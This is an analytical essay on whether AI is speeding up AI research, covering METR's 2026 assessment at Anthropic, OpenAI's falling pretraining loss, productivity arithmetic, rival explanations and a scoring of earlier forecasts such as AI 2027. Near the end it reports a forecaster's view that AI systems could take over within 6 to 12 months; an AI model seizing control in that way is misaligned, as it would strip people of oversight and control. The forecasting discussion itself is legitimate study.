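In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The experts gave 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Tripling the rate would, for example, turn 10-fold growth a year into 1,000-fold growth a year.

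The AI 2027 scenario, published the same year, was much bolder. In it, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, three times as fast by January 2027 and four times as fast by March 2027. These multipliers don't apply to the growth of training compute, so overall progress speeds up by less.

Others expected a slowdown or a longer wait. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noted that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. A company that spends 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold with the chips it has, but one that already spends half can at most double it. In February 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa published a simple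 model that predicted 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032. Lambert had argued that friction would keep progress close to linear.

Ramez Naam, a futurist who predicted the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people understood it, was still sceptical in September 2026 (Naam, 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*). According to Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the post, Naam concludes that an intelligence explosion is not imminent (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*).

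### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

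The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate was around 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

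When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. That claim is broader than METR's finding, because the index covers only well-specified tasks, whose answers a grader can check. An earlier METR study shows why the difference matters, finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench.

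METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the guess is right, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up when it began in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the team was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

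Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it from METR's report. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid revealing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. One researcher quoted in the report favoured an explanation that appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

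Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

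### A steeper line or a single jump?

A factor of 1.9 could reflect a lasting change in pace or a single large improvement. The new trend is about 29 AECI points a year, so the old one was about 15. Suppose one company gains 29 points steadily over a year, while another gains 15 steadily and 14 more from one unusually good model. Both gain 29 points that year, but if their steady rates continue, the first will gain 29 the next year and the second only 15.

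The unusually good model could be Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of its scores, suggests that Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of compute for it, in which case later models might return to a slower trend. It also warns that Anthropic may optimise its models more for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate their scores compared with independent tests. Naam had tried to correct for this by converting Mythos Preview's score to the public scale.

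In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the points quite well. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. There are too few models, and the error bars are too wide, to rule this out. An index can also fail to show changes of pace, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do.

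### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Progress comes partly from growing training compute, which AI researchers don't speed up. If compute and algorithms each supplied half of earlier progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour, because the rate rises with the square root of labour.

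The same arithmetic gives very different answers for METR's other figures. The last column weights labour at one-third, roughly its share of research spending according to Ho and Whitfill.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour gain, weight of one-half | Labour gain, weight of one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8-fold | 22-fold |
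| 3.0 | 5.0 | 25-fold | 125-fold |

The table attributes the entire speed-up to AI. Cotra allows for other causes of part of it and gets a labour gain of 4- to 9-fold. She raises this to about 10-fold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about 12-fold from internal models, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate.

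Whether the reported gains are consistent with a doubled pace depends on the weight given to labour. If that weight is one-third, doubling the pace would require a larger productivity gain than even the employees report. Labour may matter more than its share of spending suggests, or much of the speed-up may have come from something other than AI assistance.

A 10-fold gain is also hard to believe. Cotra says it would be as if each researcher did everything ten times faster, including reading, thinking and meetings. After Anthropic reported a 4-fold gain in the spring, an AI safety researcher wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even a 4-fold gain in this sense was very unlikely. Internal models have improved since then, but reaching 10-fold would be a lot of change in about half a year.

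### Why surveys and code counts are weak evidence

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). One writer in a LessWrong discussion started by the user wunan cites this trial as a reason to distrust reports from heavy users of a newer model, whose median reported gain was 2-fold and whose mean was above 3-fold. The gap between the median and the mean suggests that a few very high answers raised the mean.

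The trial is out of date. METR (2026) tried to repeat it with newer tools and thinks AI probably does speed developers up now, but the new data are "only very weak evidence" of how much. METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Its measurements of the time spent on each task also became unreliable when developers ran several AI agents at once.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median participant reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The two differ because people use some of the saved time for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher who can draw a chart in a tenth of the time may draw ten charts, nine of which may not matter. Participants put the value gain at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March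 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. These answers were consistent with each other, but participants could have overestimated by the same proportion each time. METR's own staff, who study this problem, gave estimates at the low end.

Surveys can mislead in the other direction too. In February 2026 Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence for this, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and a framing that could affect the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

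Code counts don't rely on opinion, but they measure only volume. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer now merges 8 times as much code as in 2021–2025, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa argues in a METR note that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that individual researchers' productivity has more than doubled.

The productivity gain from writing more code depends on how much coding contributes to research. In the simplest economic model, if coding has a weight of one-third, 8 times as much code makes a researcher 8^(1/3), or 2, times as productive. With a weight of 15%, the gain is only about 1.4-fold. Both estimates assume that the additional code is as useful as the old code, which is doubtful when code takes almost no effort to write.

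### The break in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. It measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which the models had not seen. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

A year of progress at the old rate would raise the probability that GPT-4o typically gives to the right token from 40.5% to 41.4%, compared with 47.3% at the new rate. The fitted line dropped by about 0.12 between February and mid-November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A drop that large would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The fit leaves out an even better internal model.

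Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, had similar losses. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text. The curve may also be distorted because GPT-4o and later models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the new tokens are 10% longer on average, a model that predicts each character as well as before would have a 10% higher loss per token, because each token contains more to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the flat stretch of the curve may hide some progress, and the contrast with 2026 would be smaller. The change in tokens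 wouldn't explain the fall since February unless OpenAI changed them again.

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. The two companies use different text and tokens, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI's capability scores don't show the same break. They stayed on trend while the loss dropped, both on the public ECI and on METR's own index, the MCI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used the MCI to track skills relevant to AI research. In a note on 5 December, three of these METR researchers suggested that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens to reason at greater length, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*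 (Techkoll, 2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

Under one version of the hypothesis, models learned from 2024 to 2025 to make much better use of long reasoning, which raised their scores while the loss hardly moved. In 2026, the underlying predictions would have improved quickly while the gains from longer reasoning grew more slowly. Together, the two could have raised scores in a fairly straight line throughout. Researchers could test this by limiting old and new models to the same small number of tokens. If the hypothesis is right, the scores should show a break in early 2026 that disappears when the limit is removed.

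### Three explanations for two speed-ups

AI assistance could explain both Anthropic's faster rise in scores and OpenAI's faster fall in loss. The main rival explanations cover one company each.

| Explanation | Company | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more and more of the research | Both | Progress keeps getting faster as models improve, and other companies with similar models speed up too |
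| Large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic late | Anthropic | Progress continues at the new pace without getting faster |
| Delayed pretraining work and unused compute came together at once | OpenAI | The loss falls quickly until the backlog is used up, then more slowly |

The second explanation, from nostalgebraist (2024), is that the 2024 speed-up in ECI scores came from OpenAI's models. The best score at any time began rising about twice as fast that year. Epoch AI dates the change to April, finds a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizon in October, and notes that both roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024 and now covers METR's report, separates the companies and finds no such change in Anthropic's models until late 2025, when their scores also began rising about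 twice as fast.

If reinforcement learning had doubled the pace of progress and AI assistance had doubled it again, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original speed. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, at a different time. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough then, so nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit them with Anthropic's.

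This is a good argument, and METR's 1.4 estimate for all developers fits it well. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute it, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total. But METR's 80% guess is about the current acceleration, and METR accepts that other factors helped to start it, so reinforcement learning could have begun the speed-up and AI assistance could now be sustaining it. A longer record would help to separate the two causes, since the effect of AI assistance should keep growing.

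Another test would use tasks that developers have neglected in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures and found none in the one based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If Anthropic's models have also improved faster on tasks like these since October 2025, late reinforcement learning would be a less convincing explanation.

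In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes what they call the null hypothesis to beat for OpenAI, which is that its progress came from ordinary human research and only the release was sudden. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. The loss curve bends at almost exactly that date. OpenAI then had five or six months before GPT-6.2, enough to finish a three- or four-month training run and use the compute that had built up in the meantime.

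This is plausible. If the improvement since February should be spread over the two years before it as well, the loss fell by about 0.16 over two and three-quarter years, or 0.06 a year, well below the 0.156 in METR's fit. GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, had already reached about the same loss as GPT-5.5, so the first part of the fall in 2026 only returned OpenAI's main models to a level the company had reached a year earlier.

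gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but criticises Cotra and Denain for not including it. OpenAI's own chief scientist gives it some indirect support. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, as early as 2027. If AI had already caused the fall in 2026, one might expect him to say so. Still, AI could have helped OpenAI's researchers finish their delayed work, and nothing public shows how much longer they would have taken without it.

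The rival account is a little less likely because it needs a separate explanation for each company. However, the AI-assistance account doesn't explain why OpenAI's capability scores stayed on trend when its loss departed from its trend. Both companies also changed other things at the same time. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Public evidence isn't yet enough to separate these causes. It is strongest against the idea that Anthropic's speed-up came simply from faster-growing training runs.

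### What the sceptics still dispute

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of predictions of sudden change from AI, thinks people read too much into how much work AI companies now delegate to AI. He argues that a company can delegate a task without automating it, or automate tasks without automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code and ship somewhat more as a result, but the benefit to their customers is unclear. He expects people to remain necessary for the work between tasks, which is hard to delegate because it is hard to specify.

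METR's assessment addresses part of this, because it measured how quickly the models improved rather than how many tasks Anthropic delegated. It doesn't address his other argument, which he calls the "production-progress paradox". Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and AI could make this worse by giving everyone similar ideas. He also says that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so people optimise what they can measure. People could easily make that mistake with a benchmark index.

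The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like a takeoff there in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Patel largely accepts the observation, and has argued that today's models are less useful in ordinary jobs because they lack basic learning abilities. But AI research could speed up long before most office workers notice, because much of it is code and experiments with measurable results. The reader's experience is therefore better evidence about the wider economy than about Anthropic.

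Lambert's doubt is harder to judge, because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Anthropic's ECI scores fit one straight line before October 2025 and a steeper one afterwards, so a supporter of Lambert could say that growth is still linear. But a steady gain in ECI goes with exponential growth in effective compute and in the length of tasks a model can complete. Lambert's friction might also explain why nobody has yet shown the new line bending upwards. If the acceleration compounds, which Cotra thinks is a reasonable default, the line should bend soon. She calculates that a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

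### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters who expected AI development to speed up were right about the direction. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slower pace, which has been wrong so far for Anthropic, although it also allowed for 2027. Naam's claim was narrower. METR's report doesn't refute him, because a doubled pace isn't an intelligence explosion, but it weakens any version of his case that relies on AI having had no visible effect on the pace of research.

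AI 2027 predicted the size and timing of the speed-up well if METR's central estimate is right. A 1.9-fold overall speed-up requires algorithms to improve about 2.8 times as fast, which the scenario expected around January 2027, so Mowshowitz thinks reality is several months ahead of the scenario. With the 1.4 estimate, algorithms improve only 1.8 times as fast, and the scenario is roughly on schedule. If AI caused just 80% of that speed-up, the figure falls to about 1.6, close to what the scenario expected for nine months earlier. The forecast therefore looks slightly too cautious or somewhat too bold, depending on which figure is right. Few other forecasts made in early 2025 were this close.

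METR's pilot forecasters can't be scored before 2029. A tripled pace is just outside METR's confidence interval for AECI, which isn't a direct measure of effective compute. The experts gave a 20% chance that the growth rate would triple in time, and the superforecasters gave 8%. If it does, their squared errors will be 0.64 and 0.85, where zero is perfect. If it doesn't, they will be 0.04 and 0.006. The superforecasters' 8% already looks low, because growth apparently reached two-thirds of the required rate more than two years before the deadline.

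Many forecasters have since changed their minds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes shorter timelines from several of them, including the team behind AI 2027. Paul Christiano, who argued for smooth progress in his debates with Yudkowsky, now thinks very rapid progress could begin soon and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Such large revisions in response to one report suggest that the earlier forecasts rested on little evidence about how strong the feedback is now.

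AI 2027 also named a cause, AI research agents, and METR's 80% guess agrees with it. This part of its record deserves the least credit for now, because the one earlier doubling that researchers can examine in public data, OpenAI's in 2024, came mainly from a new training method that people developed. A forecaster who had attributed that doubling to AI assistance would have been right about the speed but wrong about the cause.
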